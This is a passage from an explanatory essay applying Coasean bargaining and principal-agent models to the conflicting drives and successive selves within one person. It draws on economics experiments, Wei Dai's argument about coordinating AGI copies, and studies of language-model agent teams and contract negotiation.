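A similar problem could arise in an agent that lets its drives bargain but overrules them when something important comes up. The drive for rest may give up tonight in return for an early night tomorrow. If the controller might cancel the early night because of a friend's birthday, the promise is worth less to that drive today. The controller could therefore discourage even bargains that it never overrules.

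### A planner and its doers

Whether central control is worthwhile also depends on what the controller knows. Suppose again that a deal between the drives costs 5 and could gain at most 4, so they never bargain. On half of all evenings, staying out is worth 10 to company and costs rest 6. On the other half, it is worth 6 to company and costs rest 10. A controller that sees these values and costs 1 per evening will keep the person out only when company has more at stake, for an average joint gain of 1 per evening after its cost. A controller that can't see the values must keep the person either out every evening or home every evening. Both rules have an average joint gain of 0 before the controller's cost, so the drives lose 1 per evening on average.

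Economists' models of the mind differ in how much the controller knows. In 1981, Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin proposed that a person consists of a planner, who cares about the person's whole life, and a series of doers, who each care only about consumption in their own period. Thaler and Shefrin compared the relationship to that between a firm's owner and its manager.

Their planner knows how each doer will respond, so its problem is control rather than missing information. It can make indulgence less attractive, for example through guilt, but guilt also spoils some of the pleasure the planner wants the person to have. Or it can restrict the doer's options with a rule against borrowing or a savings account locked until Christmas. The model explains why people choose such restrictions even though a fully rational saver would have no use for them. It also predicts that people whose employers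 enrol them in a pension plan will not reduce their other savings by the full amount of the pension contributions.

### A controller that cannot see what the person would enjoy

*The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2008) models a controller with incomplete information. The controller is a brain system that cares about the future but doesn't know how valuable consumption is today. Another system knows this but is more concerned with the present. The controller can't rely on that system's reports, because the shortsighted system would gain by exaggerating the value of consuming today.

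The best rule for the farsighted system is to link consumption to work in the same period. Suppose a large treat gives the shortsighted system 8 units of utility on a special day and 4 on an ordinary one, and an extra hour of work reduces its utility by 5. If the treat requires the extra hour, the shortsighted system will choose it only on special days. In the working paper that preceded the article, Brocas and Carrillo (2006) summarised the rule as "work more today if you want to consume more today". Someone who follows this rule may insist on earning each treat on the same day, even when it would be easier to do the work later.

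Brocas and Carrillo also show that decreasing impatience follows from this combination of hidden information and different time horizons. A person with decreasing impatience minds waiting from today until tomorrow more than waiting an extra day a month from now. Many models of self-control assume this pattern.

In another version, the informed system gives too much weight to tempting goods. The controller then does best to cap consumption and let the informed system choose any amount up to the cap, a rule that the working paper describes as "consume what you want, just don't abuse". This lets the person respond to real differences in what they would enjoy, while limiting the damage from temptation.

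### A controller that rations the brain's resources

*Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2014) models a person doing three tasks at once. In the model, a controller divides a fixed supply of processing resources among three brain systems, each responsible for one task. The controller knows how much the first system needs for a routine movement, such as lifting an object. It doesn't know the needs of the other two, which handle harder tasks such as recognising a face or understanding speech. Each system seeks only enough resources for its own task, while the controller seeks the best total performance. There are no side payments, so the controller can influence the systems only through the resources it allocates.

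Alonso and colleagues prove that the best rule is to cap the amount given to each of the two systems whose needs are hidden. A system's cap can depend on the other system's request but not on its own, because otherwise it would request whatever amount raised its cap. Each system is guaranteed some amount and receives more only if the other does not use all of its own guarantee.

Suppose the brain has 30 units of resources and the routine task could use all of them. Each of the other two tasks needs between 0 and 30 units, with every amount equally likely. If the tasks are equally important and the loss from a shortage grows with the square of the shortage, the best guarantee is 6 units for each of the two systems. When one system needs n units, with n below 6, the cap on the other rises to (30 − 2n)/3. The table shows what the two systems receive, and the routine task gets the rest.

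| Needs of the two systems | If the controller sees their needs | If their needs are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 |
| 3 and 20 | 0 and 10 | 3 and 8 |
| 20 and 20 | 6.7 and 6.7 | 6 and 6 |

A controller that knew what each task needed would take resources from easy tasks to reduce larger shortages elsewhere. When it lacks this information, it gives the easy tasks everything they require. The model therefore predicts that a person doing several things at once will do the simple ones perfectly and the difficult ones badly. It also predicts inertia if the controller learns from experience, because a task that has been demanding in the past will receive more resources now.

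The controller can apply this rule without collecting detailed reports. It releases some resources, lets each system take what it can use, and then decides whether to release more. The systems need no information about one another. This takes much less work than a bargain in which each system has to compare complete plans.

Brain imaging studies provide some evidence for such a controller, having found that parts of the lateral prefrontal cortex are more active when people perform two tasks together than one after the other. Alonso and colleagues consider central control a reasonable hypothesis, but acknowledge that brain activity alone cannot show exactly what these regions do. They also assume the hierarchy from the start, so their results show how a controller should deal with parts that hide their needs, but not that costly bargaining caused the brain to develop one.

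### Dai's argument for merging

If all the parts shared the controller's goal, the controller could ask them what they knew. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, had suggested in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AI systems might merge their utility functions. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) described another way to share a goal, which doesn't require explicit utility functions. A company could use copies of one artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with broad, human-level abilities), and all the copies could serve the same person's intentions.

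According to Dai, human companies stop growing because their coordination costs rise faster than the number of employees. Many of these costs come from differences in values. Employees withhold information, managers pay to monitor them, and people miss worthwhile trades because they cannot trust what the other side tells them. Copies of one AGI with the same goal would avoid almost all of these costs, so their company could grow much larger. Dai saw no efficiency reason for it to stop growing before it controlled the entire economy.

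In Williamson's terms, the copies would still have bounded rationality and might still make specific investments, but they would have no motive for opportunism. A general promise to pursue the shared goal could therefore fill the gaps in their agreements.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that large organisations have other costs. In the large companies where he had worked, his difficulty was that the company's plan was too large and complex to understand easily, not that his aims differed from the company's. Communicating such a plan could be costly even among AI systems that agreed on everything.

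Dai answered that the company could run its divisions like separate firms, with a chief executive who stepped in only for rare gains from coordination. This proposal, which Dai took from the economist Robin Hanson, is close to selective intervention. Shared goals make it more credible, because the chief executive has nothing to gain by cheating a division, and the division doesn't need its own profits as a reward for effort. Shah worried that the company would lose information about which divisions were efficient if they no longer competed with other firms. Dai thought separate accounts would show which ones were losing money, though it might be hard to judge how much an unprofitable division helped the others.

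Shah eventually became more convinced that conflicts of interest were the larger problem. Dai still had some doubt because Hanson had said that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination".

The argument is strongest for parts that are copies of one system. Dai agreed that AI services built for different tasks would probably still have conflicting interests. The drives toward company and rest are more like those services than like copies. Giving the two drives the same goal would end their conflict, but only by replacing at least one of them.

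Parts with identical goals would still have to communicate and process information. If one copy learns that a road has closed while another is choosing a route, they have nothing to bargain over, but the first must still send a message and the second must read it. If 100 copies each report ten facts a day, a central copy has 1,000 reports to process. It can reduce this work by asking for summaries, but then each copy has to guess which details will matter. A single agent that stored its knowledge in several places would also have to do this kind of communication and computation.

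### Centralised and decentralised teams of AI agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured such costs in teams of language-model agents. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In a centralised team, an orchestrator divided the task among other agents and combined their results. In a decentralised team, all the agents exchanged messages and tried to reach a consensus. The third kind was a hybrid of these two. In the fourth, the agents worked alone, and a final step joined their answers.

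The experiment covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six sets of tasks and 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Every arrangement had the same tools and task instructions. To keep the comparison fair, Kim and colleagues matched the total number of steps across arrangements, so each agent in a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone. The table gives average success rates on five of the six sets.

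| Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

On the sixth set, which involved command-line tasks, centralised teams succeeded 27.8 per cent of the time and single agents 34.4 per cent.

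Centralised teams did slightly better in financial analysis and software repair, though the gap in software repair was only about two attempts out of 160. Decentralised teams did better in the other three rows. The task mattered more than who was in charge. In financial analysis, an orchestrator could ask one agent to follow regulatory news, another to read company filings and a third to assess the effects on operations. These jobs needed little communication until the end.

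The Minecraft tasks were short sequences in which each step depended on the last. A single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because the recipe was instantly available and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used up its limited budget on messages, and its success rate was half that of a single agent.

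Having a centre did not reduce the overhead of coordination. Kim and colleagues estimated that overhead at 285 per cent of a single agent's use for centralised teams and 263 per cent for decentralised ones. The analysis included teams of no more than four agents, and a centre might reduce overhead more in a larger group. Ten agents that all talk to one another have 45 pairs to maintain, compared with nine pairs if nine of them talk only to the tenth.

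Central control may help more with errors. Kim and colleagues estimated how much coordination failures multiplied the work, and found a factor of 4.4 for centralised teams, 7.8 for decentralised ones and 17.2 for agents that never communicated. They credit the orchestrator with catching mistakes before the final answer. But failure rates differed much less, and the estimated factor did not significantly predict success once their statistical model included other measures of coordination.

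That model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the configurations that Kim and colleagues held back for testing. It also suggested that extra agents tend to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, since decentralised teams improved on a single agent's 62.9 per cent in office work.

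The results support Shah's point that agents can lose a great deal by dividing up a task even when they agree on its goal. They are much weaker evidence about drives with different goals, because the agents in each team were working toward the same result and had no reason to exaggerate their needs to the orchestrator or break promises to each other. A controller of conflicting drives would face the same communication costs, and would also need a rule, such as a cap or a link between treats and work, to deal with drives that gain by misleading it.

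## Whether the selves within one person can bargain

The drives toward company and rest exist side by side, so a person can satisfy one tonight and the other tomorrow. Economists who study self-control often divide a person differently, into successive selves, each of which is the person at one time. Tonight's self enjoys the party that gives tomorrow's self a headache, and tomorrow's self can't object until the party is over.

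### Costs that fall on a later self

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who causes it, such as smoke from a factory. Some economists call a cost that people impose on their own later selves an internality, and they recommend taxing the harmful habit as Pigou recommended taxing the factory. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Koszegi calculated in 2001 that internalities would justify a cigarette tax of at least about a dollar a pack. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin analysed similar taxes on unhealthy food.

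The idea of conflicting selves comes from decreasing impatience. Many people prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. A tax would offset the extra weight they give to immediate rewards.

### Whitman's Coasean reply

In *Against the New Paternalism*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Whitman (2006) argues that these economists copied Pigou's theory and overlooked Coase's criticism of it. He accepts the idea of multiple selves for the sake of argument, then applies Coase's reasoning to them.

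He first points out that harm is reciprocal, since eating cake harms the later self and preventing it harms the present one. A self that cares about the future can also do damage by throwing away the cigarettes or spoiling a pleasure with guilt, and misers and workaholics may suffer from too much self-control. Inconsistency also doesn't show which self should give way, because a person could be consistent by always taking the $110 or by always taking the $100.

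Coase aimed to avoid the more serious of two harms, which requires a way to compare them. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, doubted that anyone could make this comparison. His example was Captain Ahab, who begs his shipmates not to cauterise the stump of his leg, although doing so may save his life. Schelling concluded that he could no more weigh the pain against the life for himself than he could for two different people. A bargain would avoid the need for this comparison, because each self would only have to decide whether it preferred the deal to no deal.

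Whitman also argues that the later self may be able to avoid the harm with less sacrifice than the earlier self. If a person would rather exercise for half an hour than give up dessert, a tax on dessert encourages the option they like less. Sometimes the best response is to eat the dessert and accept the harm.

Finally, if the selves can bargain, a tax may stop a person from consuming something worth more than the harm it does. Suppose a Twinkie, a snack cake, is worth $5 to the present self and does $4 of harm to the future self. Without a tax, the person eats it, as they should, because the future self would pay at most $4 to prevent this. A tax of $1.50 reduces the present self's gain to $3.50, so the future self can offer $3.75 for abstaining, and the present self accepts. If the present self borrows to pay the tax, the future self has to repay the $1.50 and also bears the $4 of harm.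 It will then offer up to $5.50, which is more than the snack is worth to the present self, so the person again abstains.

Whitman accepts that the case for the tax is stronger if the selves cannot bargain, provided that the present self pays it. If the present self borrows the money instead, it eats as much as before and the future self is poorer. He expects that people make some internal deals but not others.

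### Three kinds of internal deal

Whitman describes three kinds of deal. The first, which he takes from George Ainslie's research on self-control, is mutual restraint. Each successive self would like to start a diet tomorrow, but would rather start today than never, so the selves all agree to limit their indulgences.

The second kind of deal divides control. Someone might decide to drink only in company, or to ignore a diet while on holiday. A gambler might set up a separate fund, which limits losses but allows play without guilt. The exceptions compensate the part of the person that cares about the present. Whitman cites research in which people chose luxuries over cash as lottery prizes, deliberately committing themselves to indulge.

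The third is a trade of one good for another. Suppose the part that cares about the future controls the money and the part that cares about the present controls the eating. The future-minded part can offer to buy a CD if the other gives up the fried chicken. Whitman supports this with evidence that people are more likely to choose a luxury reward from a loyalty scheme when they have worked harder to earn it.

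In an exchange, each party controls something that the other wants and gives it up only because the other does the same. Mutual restraint between successive selves doesn't quite fit, because if Monday's self gives up a treat and Tuesday's self does not, Monday's self cannot take the sacrifice back. The division of control fits better, but only because Whitman changes what he means by a self. The parties are now lasting interests that exist at the same time, so each can retaliate if the other breaks the deal. The trade in chicken and CDs also requires lasting interests, and the one that cares about the future must be able to withhold the CD. Otherwise the other interest could have both the chicken and the CD.

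Even when the behaviour fits, it may have a simpler explanation. A single agent that enjoyed gambling but feared ruin would set up the same fund. One that wanted a treat might choose the CD because it was less unhealthy than the chicken.

### Free riding on later selves

A free rider enjoys a shared benefit without contributing to it. Elster (1985), in *Weakness of Will and the Free-Rider Problem*, relates this to giving in to temptation. One dessert barely harms a person's health, just as one unpaid fare barely harms a bus company, so each self has an excuse to leave the sacrifice to the others.

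In *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*, the philosopher Natalie Gold illustrates the problem with Jo, who has two days to study for an exam. Each day of study lowers her utility by 3 that day and raises it by 5 on the day of the exam. Each self cares about all of Jo's experiences but counts its own twice. The table gives the value of each outcome to the first day's self and then to the second day's self.

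| | Jo studies on day 2 | Jo rests on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jo studies on day 1 | 1 and 1 | −1 and 2 |
| Jo rests on day 1 | 2 and −1 | 0 and 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both selves prefer studying on both days to resting on both, but each does better by resting, whatever the other does. The second day's self will rest even if the first has studied, and the first foresees this and rests too.

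### Each choice as a precedent

Ainslie's solution is that people treat a choice as a precedent for later choices of the same kind. Ainslie and Monterosso describe the will as the product of a relationship among a person's successive motivational states that resembles a prisoner's dilemma. They assume hyperbolic discounting, which means dividing a reward's value by its delay. The idea also works with the simpler assumption that each self gives half weight to everything after tonight.

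Suppose a late night is worth 6 at the time and −10 the next day, and tonight's self gives everything after tonight half weight. One late night is then worth 6 − 5 = 1 to tonight's self, so the person stays out. But if the person believes that staying out tonight will lead to staying out tomorrow as well, tonight's self also counts tomorrow's late night, which is worth half of 6 − 10, or −2. The total is −1, so the person goes home. If tonight's choice would set the pattern for five nights, staying out would be worth 1 − 8 = −7.

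This explains why people who want to change a habit often prefer rigid rules. "Never on a weeknight" makes any lapse obvious, while "not too often" lets each self decide that tonight does not count. Whitman notes that such rules can be too rigid, since people may refuse even a harmless exception in case it becomes a precedent.

The belief can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose each self goes home if all the earlier ones did, and otherwise stays out. Until one stays out, each self has a reason to go home, because staying out would start an endless series of late nights. After a lapse, each self expects the later ones to stay out whatever it does, so it might as well stay out and gain 1.

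Cooperation of this kind can fail for at least two reasons. Elster notes that nobody has a reason to cooperate in a round they know to be the last, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. This could affect Jo, who knows the date of her exam, but people rarely know which late night will be their last. The second reason is that a lapse may not lead to more late nights, because the selves would all do better to forget it and begin again on Monday. If tonight's self expects this, it has less reason to go home.

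The third reason is that the players change. In an ordinary repeated game, a player who cheats today is still there tomorrow to suffer for it. Each successive self is gone by then, so the precedent deters it only to the extent that it cares about later selves. If tonight's self gave them no weight, staying out would be worth 6 to it, however many late nights followed.

Gold doubts that ideas of reciprocity and social contract apply to one person over time. She suggests that a self can instead identify with the whole person and ask what that person should do. Suppose Jo passes only if she studies on both days. Her experiences add up to 4 if she studies twice, −3 if she studies once and 0 if she rests on both days. If p is the probability that the second day's self will also take the whole person's point of view, the first day's self should study when 4p − 3(1 − p) > 0, or p > 3/7. The first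 self has to trust the second, but neither pays or threatens the other.

### Why a later self cannot buy restraint

A sceptic can argue that successive selves have no way to pay one another. Rasmusen (2012), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, models a person who lives for three periods. Smoking in the second period brings a pleasure worth 1 and does harm in the third. Suppose the harm is 1.5, the interest rate is 10 per cent, and the second self cares only about its own period. A payment worth 1 to the second self would cost the third self 1.1, so both would gain if the third self gave up between 1.1 and 1.5 to stop the second from smoking.

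For a later self to pay an earlier one, the payment would have to travel backward in time. Rasmusen acknowledges that the two selves never meet, and uses the imaginary trade only to judge whether a ban on smoking would be efficient. Only borrowing can move money from the future to the present, and it lets the earlier selves take the money without giving up anything in return. When Rasmusen allows it, the impatient first self borrows against all the later income and spends it, so the third self has nothing to offer.

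Thrifty people face the opposite problem. Someone who is saving has already decided that the money will do more good later, so getting some of it back now is not a reward. In one of Rasmusen's examples, an extra dollar is worth 1 to the present self, but the later self would lose 2. If the present self gives the later self's losses a weight of 0.8, accepting the dollar brings it a gain of 1 and a loss of 1.6. Such a person might give up smoking for $3,000 from a stranger but refuse the same amount from a future self who would gladly pay $4,000.

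An earlier self can leave money to a later one on condition that it behaves, but the condition is hard to enforce because the self that set it is gone by the time it applies. Schelling thought negotiation would be hard, though perhaps not impossible, for selves that are never present together and have no mediator. He imagined each self hiring an attorney to agree terms on its behalf, but such an agreement would have no legal standing. In law, a promise needs a second party, who can release the first from it. Someone who promises himself never to smoke can release himself whenever he wants a cigarette.

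Other people can help, but the bargain is then with them rather than with a later self. In Schelling's example, someone who wants discipline can join the army, which has its own interest in holding him to the contract. Many of the methods Schelling lists involve no bargain. A person who keeps no alcohol in the house or puts the alarm clock across the room controls a later self without offering it anything, as the planner does in Thaler and Shefrin's model.

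The sceptic can also question whether the selves exist. Schelling said only that people act as if two selves were alternately in command, though he wondered whether this might sometimes be literally true. If the selves are just a way to describe changing preferences, saying they made a deal adds nothing to the observation that the person showed restraint.

These objections are strong against bargains between successive selves, but much weaker against bargains between lasting drives. The drive toward rest persists from Monday to Tuesday, so the drive toward company can compensate it on Tuesday for a concession made on Monday. If the drive toward company fails to do so, the drive toward rest may be able to retaliate by spoiling the next party. Whether a person's selves can bargain therefore depends largely on whether they are successive selves or lasting drives.

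### Dividing a budget between two selves

Lasting selves might also reach a compromise without negotiating. *Allocation among multiple selves* (Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2025) models a person as two selves, Hot and Cold, and a central system called Ego. Ego divides a resource such as money, time or attention between the two selves, which then spend their shares independently. Both selves benefit from whatever either one buys, but Hot cares more than Cold about a tempting good. Ego chooses the division that maximises a weighted average of their utilities.

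In their numerical example, Hot would spend 70 per cent of the budget on the tempting good, and Cold would spend 40 per cent. Suppose the budget is 100. If Ego gives Cold only 20, Cold spends it all on ordinary goods. Hot spends 70 of its 80 on the tempting good and 10 on ordinary goods, so their combined spending matches the mixture Hot prefers. If Cold receives more than 60, it can secure its preferred mixture in the same way. If Cold receives between 30 and 60, neither can secure its preferred mixture, so Hot buys only the tempting good and Cold buys only ordinary goods.

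Liu and colleagues prove that Ego always chooses a division in this middle range. With equal weights, the best division in the example gives Cold about 46. Each self therefore buys a more extreme mixture than it would with the whole budget, but the person ends up with a compromise.

The compromise is Pareto efficient because any shift toward one self's preferred mixture would make the other worse off. Liu and colleagues also show that, with a suitable rule for weighing the selves' gains, Ego can reproduce the Nash bargaining solution, a standard prediction of how two parties would divide the gains from a deal. An efficient outcome is therefore possible without bargaining, provided the central system knows both selves' preferences and cares about both.

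In the model, the selves would be difficult to detect, because a single agent that maximised the same weighted average would buy exactly the same goods. Only someone who could see which self bought what would be able to see the specialisation.

### How to tell a bargain from a change of mind

Many patterns that suggest separate selves also fit a single agent whose preferences change. According to a study that Liu and colleagues cite, purchases of healthy food decline from January to December each year. The study explains this with shifting weights on a healthy self and an unhealthy one, but a single person who gradually lost enthusiasm for healthy food would show the same decline.

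Schelling offers a way to distinguish conflict from an ordinary change of taste. A traveller who expects to want a late film might book a room with a television to provide for that later preference, or pay extra for a room without one to defeat it. Paying to avoid the television is good evidence of conflict, but not of a bargain, because the earlier self gets its way without giving the later self anything in return.

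Evidence of bargaining would have to show that the terms depend on what each side could do without a deal. Suppose an evening snack is worth 5 to a self that cares about present pleasure and is a loss of 8 to a self that cares about future health. If they share the gain equally, the person will skip the snack in return for another treat worth 6.5. Now suppose the cupboard has a lock, and using it would be an inconvenience of 6 to the health self. Without a deal, the health self would lock the cupboard and the pleasure self would get no snack. Both would then prefer any treat worth between 0 and 6 to using the lock, and an equal split gives a treat worth 3.

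If the two interests bargain, people who get a lock should reward themselves less for going without the snack, even if they never use the lock. A single agent with changing preferences would still value the snack at 5 when evening came, so a treat worth 3 would not be enough to replace it. The lock might also affect people just by reminding them of their diet. An experimenter could test this by giving a second group a lock that they knew was broken. If only the working lock led people to accept smaller treats, the difference would be hard to explain without some kind of bargaining.

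## Do parties reach the efficient deal when bargaining is nearly free?

Two drives that can bargain at no cost may still fail to agree, as Samuelson's objection implies. In *The Problem of Social Cost Revisited* (1972), the legal scholar Donald Regan pointed out that the Coase theorem must assume not only zero transaction costs but also that the parties will take the available gains instead of holding out for a larger share.

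Suppose again that the drive toward rest holds the entitlement and that a deal to stay at the party would create a surplus of 4. Each drive can insist on 3 or be flexible. If only one insists, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both are flexible, they get 2 each. If both insist, the person goes home and neither gains anything. A drive that thinks the other will probably be flexible does better on average by insisting. If both drives think this, both insist and the deal fails, even though negotiating took no time or effort.

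Coase expected such failures to be rare, and economists have since tested this in the laboratory. *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2015) lists perfect property rights, enforceable contracts and preferences that everyone knows among the theorem's conditions. An experimenter can set up all three and see whether people then reach the efficient deal.

### Hoffman and Spitzer's experiments

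Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer ran the first well-known test in 1982. Two people sat face to face and chose a number from a table that set both their payments. Backstrom, Eckel and colleagues (2023), in *Behind the Screens*, reproduce one of the tables:

| Number | Payment to A | Payment to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $12 | $12 |
| 1 | $4 | $10 | $14 |
| 2 | $6 | $6 | $12 |
| 3 | $8 | $4 | $12 |
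| 4 | $9 | $2 | $11 |
| 5 | $10 | $1 | $11 |
| 6 | $11 | $0 | $11 |

A coin flip made one person the controller, who could pick any number without the other's consent. The other person could offer some of their earnings in return for a different choice. If they agreed, both signed a written statement, and the experimenters enforced the payment.

The efficient choice is number 1, which pays A $4 and B $10, for a total of $14. If A is the controller, A can get $11 without a deal by picking number 6, so B has to offer at least $7 for number 1 and can afford up to $10. If B is the controller, B can get $12 without a deal by picking number 0, so A has to offer at least $2 and can afford up to $4. Under the Coase theorem, the pair should choose number 1 in both cases.

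When both people could see all the payments, 23 of 24 pairs made the efficient choice. The worst results came from three-person groups in which two people jointly controlled the decision and each person had limited information about the payments. Only nine of 15 chose efficiently. These groups are probably more like the parts of an agent than the pairs are, since it may be unclear which drive is in charge or how much a decision matters to the others. But 15 groups is a small sample, and larger groups can still reach efficient deals. In a 1986 study, Hoffman and Spitzer found that more than 90 per cent of groups of four, ten and twenty people chose efficiently, even with limited information.

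The way people divided the money was less consistent with theory. Backstrom and colleagues report that a third of the pairs who met for one decision split the total equally, as did 90 per cent of those who met for two. An equal split of $14 gives A $7, which is $4 less than A could have taken without B's consent.

If people reached efficient deals only because they were generous, the result would not apply to drives that have no sense of fairness. In 1985, Hoffman and Spitzer tried to make controllers feel entitled to their position. Some pairs played a game for it, and the experimenters told some winners that they had earned the right to decide. When pairs played the game and the winner was told this, only four of 22 pairs split the money equally, compared with nine or ten pairs in each of the other conditions. Yet 21 of those 22 pairs chose the efficient outcome, as did 78 of the 86 pairs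 in the whole study. People could therefore reach efficient deals without dividing the gains evenly.

The side payments mattered much more. Glenn Harrison and Michael McKee ran a control version without them, and none of its 12 decisions was efficient. Without side payments, a selfish A picks number 6 from Hoffman and Spitzer's table, and a selfish B picks number 0. Neither picks number 1, because it isn't the best choice for either of them. Two drives without a currency are in the same position, unless they can trade a concession tonight for one tomorrow.

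### Bargaining by chat

Backstrom and colleagues repeated the experiment with some pairs bargaining in person and others typing to an anonymous partner. They also varied how the controller got the position and whether partners met for one decision or two. Each person made ten decisions, so the researchers could see whether behaviour changed with practice.

Bargaining by chat produced a share of efficient decisions 22.5 percentage points lower than bargaining in person. Practice helped in both settings, but only about 80 per cent of later decisions were efficient by chat, compared with nearly all in person. By the researchers' measure, controllers were also more than four times as self-regarding by chat. They often rejected efficient proposals that would have required them to bargain or to accept less than they could take alone.

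Backstrom and colleagues suggest that people give money away in person partly to avoid an awkward conflict. If people simply cared about their partner's earnings, the move to a screen should not have changed their behaviour so much. The later deals by chat depended on people without control learning to propose terms that gave the controller more.

The in-person and chat settings also differed in procedure. The *Online Appendix for "Behind the Screens"* (Backstrom, Eckel and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the instructions for both. In person, a pair talked and then filled in one form. By chat, the controller first picked a number, and the pair then had at most three minutes to negotiate a change. Both had to click a button marked "Deal", the person without control had to write a contract, and the controller had to accept it. If they missed any of these steps, the controller's first choice stood.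 Some of the lost efficiency may therefore have come from the chat procedure making agreement harder, which would count as a transaction cost.

Other studies comparing bargaining by computer and in person have had mixed results. Among those that Backstrom and colleagues review, Croson found in 1999 that negotiating by computer did not reduce efficiency. In a 2008 study of coalition formation, Diermeier and his coauthors found that 70 per cent of groups were efficient in person and 11 per cent by computer.

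Secure rights can make efficient deals less likely, which is surprising because trade requires clear rights. Cherry and Shogren (2005) found that bargaining was less efficient when rights were more secure, and Backstrom and colleagues found that chat did more damage when controllers had won their position. A controller with a secure right can ignore every offer and still do fairly well. Likewise, if a firm habit always sends a person home at eleven, the drive toward rest may have little reason to consider what the drive toward company could offer.

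Drives don't feel embarrassment, so anonymous chat is probably a better guide to how they bargain than face-to-face conversation. Most of the later decisions made by chat were efficient, which is still quite favourable to Coase. But the results don't support the assumption that parts will always reach an efficient deal if they can talk.

### When only one side knows its own costs

Most of these people could see what each choice was worth to their partner. In *Contracting under asymmetric information and externalities*, Nieken and Schmitz (2025) removed this advantage. One player could carry out a project that benefited the other. Both knew the project was always worthwhile overall, but only the first player knew whether it was also in his or her own interest.

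A similar problem could arise between drives. Suppose rest holds the entitlement, and staying out is always worth 10 to company. On half of all evenings the person is tired, and rest loses 6 if they stay out. On the others the person is restless and would sleep badly after an early night, so rest gains 2 if they stay out. Only rest can tell which kind of evening it is. If company offers 6 every time, rest always agrees and company keeps 4. If company offers nothing, the person stays out half the time and company gains 5 on average. So company does better by offering nothing, and the person goes home on tired evenings, even though staying out would have produced a joint gain of 4.

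Company cannot solve this by compensating rest only on tired evenings, because rest would always claim to be tired. The problem disappears if company values staying out enough. When staying out is worth 20 to company, offering 6 every time leaves it with 14, while offering nothing leaves it with an average of 10.

For Nieken and Schmitz's experiment, theory predicts that an efficient agreement is always possible if the benefit to the other player is large, but not if it is small. Behaviour broadly followed this pattern. But even when the benefit was large, players missed the efficient outcome in a substantial fraction of cases, both when one player made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and when the two could discuss terms freely.

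Bargaining also often fails outside the laboratory. *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (2025) estimates that, for the median product on eBay, 37 per cent of negotiations end without a sale even when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. Sending an offer takes little effort, but a disappointed buyer, unlike a drive, can look for another seller.

### Language models that can sign contracts

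Experiments with AI systems can test bargainers that feel no embarrassment, though systems trained on human writing may still imitate human manners. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces CT-Bench, a board game that tests whether language models find trades that benefit both players.

The board is a four-by-four grid of mostly red and blue squares. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of the same colour. Both players start with two green chips, and one also has 14 red chips while the other has 14 blue. Reaching the opposite corner earns 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left. A player who doesn't get there scores nothing.

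On half of the 80 boards, the red player can finish alone, but the blue player needs at least one red chip. Suppose red can finish in six moves and score 70, while blue would score 0 without help. If red uses a chip for one of blue's moves, red scores 65 and blue scores 75. If blue also uses two chips for red's moves, red scores 75 and blue scores 65, so both do better than they would alone. The total is 140 either way, so blue's chips only give red a reason to help.

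In the main version of the game, players can promise to pay for each other's moves but can break the promise when the time comes. In another version they trade chips directly. Wyse and colleagues tested both versions without contracts and with three types of contract, which the players could negotiate before moving:

- In a points contract, a player who finishes gives the other up to 20 points.
- In a coded tile contract, the players specify which squares they will pay for, and the program makes the payments automatically. A player who has run out of the promised chips scores 0.
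- A plain-language tile contract covers the same kind of promise, but another language model reads the negotiation and decides which moves it covers.

Each of six models played against a copy of itself, with instructions to maximise its own score. The table shows the average joint score as a percentage of the maximum, and how often both players on unequal boards beat the score each could have got alone.

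| Contract | Joint score with promises | Both gain with promises | Joint score with chip trading | Both gain with chip trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0% | 81% | 20% |
| Points | 78% | 10% | 82% | 26% |
| Coded tiles | 89% | 6% | 84% | 17% |
| Plain-language tiles | 75% | 9% | 73% | 13% |

The joint score is the better test of Coase's efficiency claim, because an outcome can be efficient even if one player gains nothing. By this measure, coded tile contracts helped most when promises were not binding. On unequal boards they raised the blue player's average score by 68 per cent, but made no significant difference to red's. The models often agreed that each player would pay for the same number of squares, although red could have demanded more. Many of these contracts would have given a selfish red player no reason to sign.

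Both players gained more often when they could trade chips. A leftover chip is worth 5 points to whoever holds it at the end, so chips can serve as a currency. This fits Harrison and McKee's result, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the currency, because players exchange chips at once and so don't have to trust each other to keep a promise.

A contract can also make matters worse. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both finished 61 per cent of the time without a contract, 79 per cent with a coded tile contract and 46 per cent with a plain-language one. Both types of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player on average, so the players still had to arrange some help later. Those with plain-language contracts did so less often and usually cited the contract when they refused, as if it settled everything. The parts of an agent might likewise leave an issue unsettled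 because they have already agreed on a rule that covers most of it.

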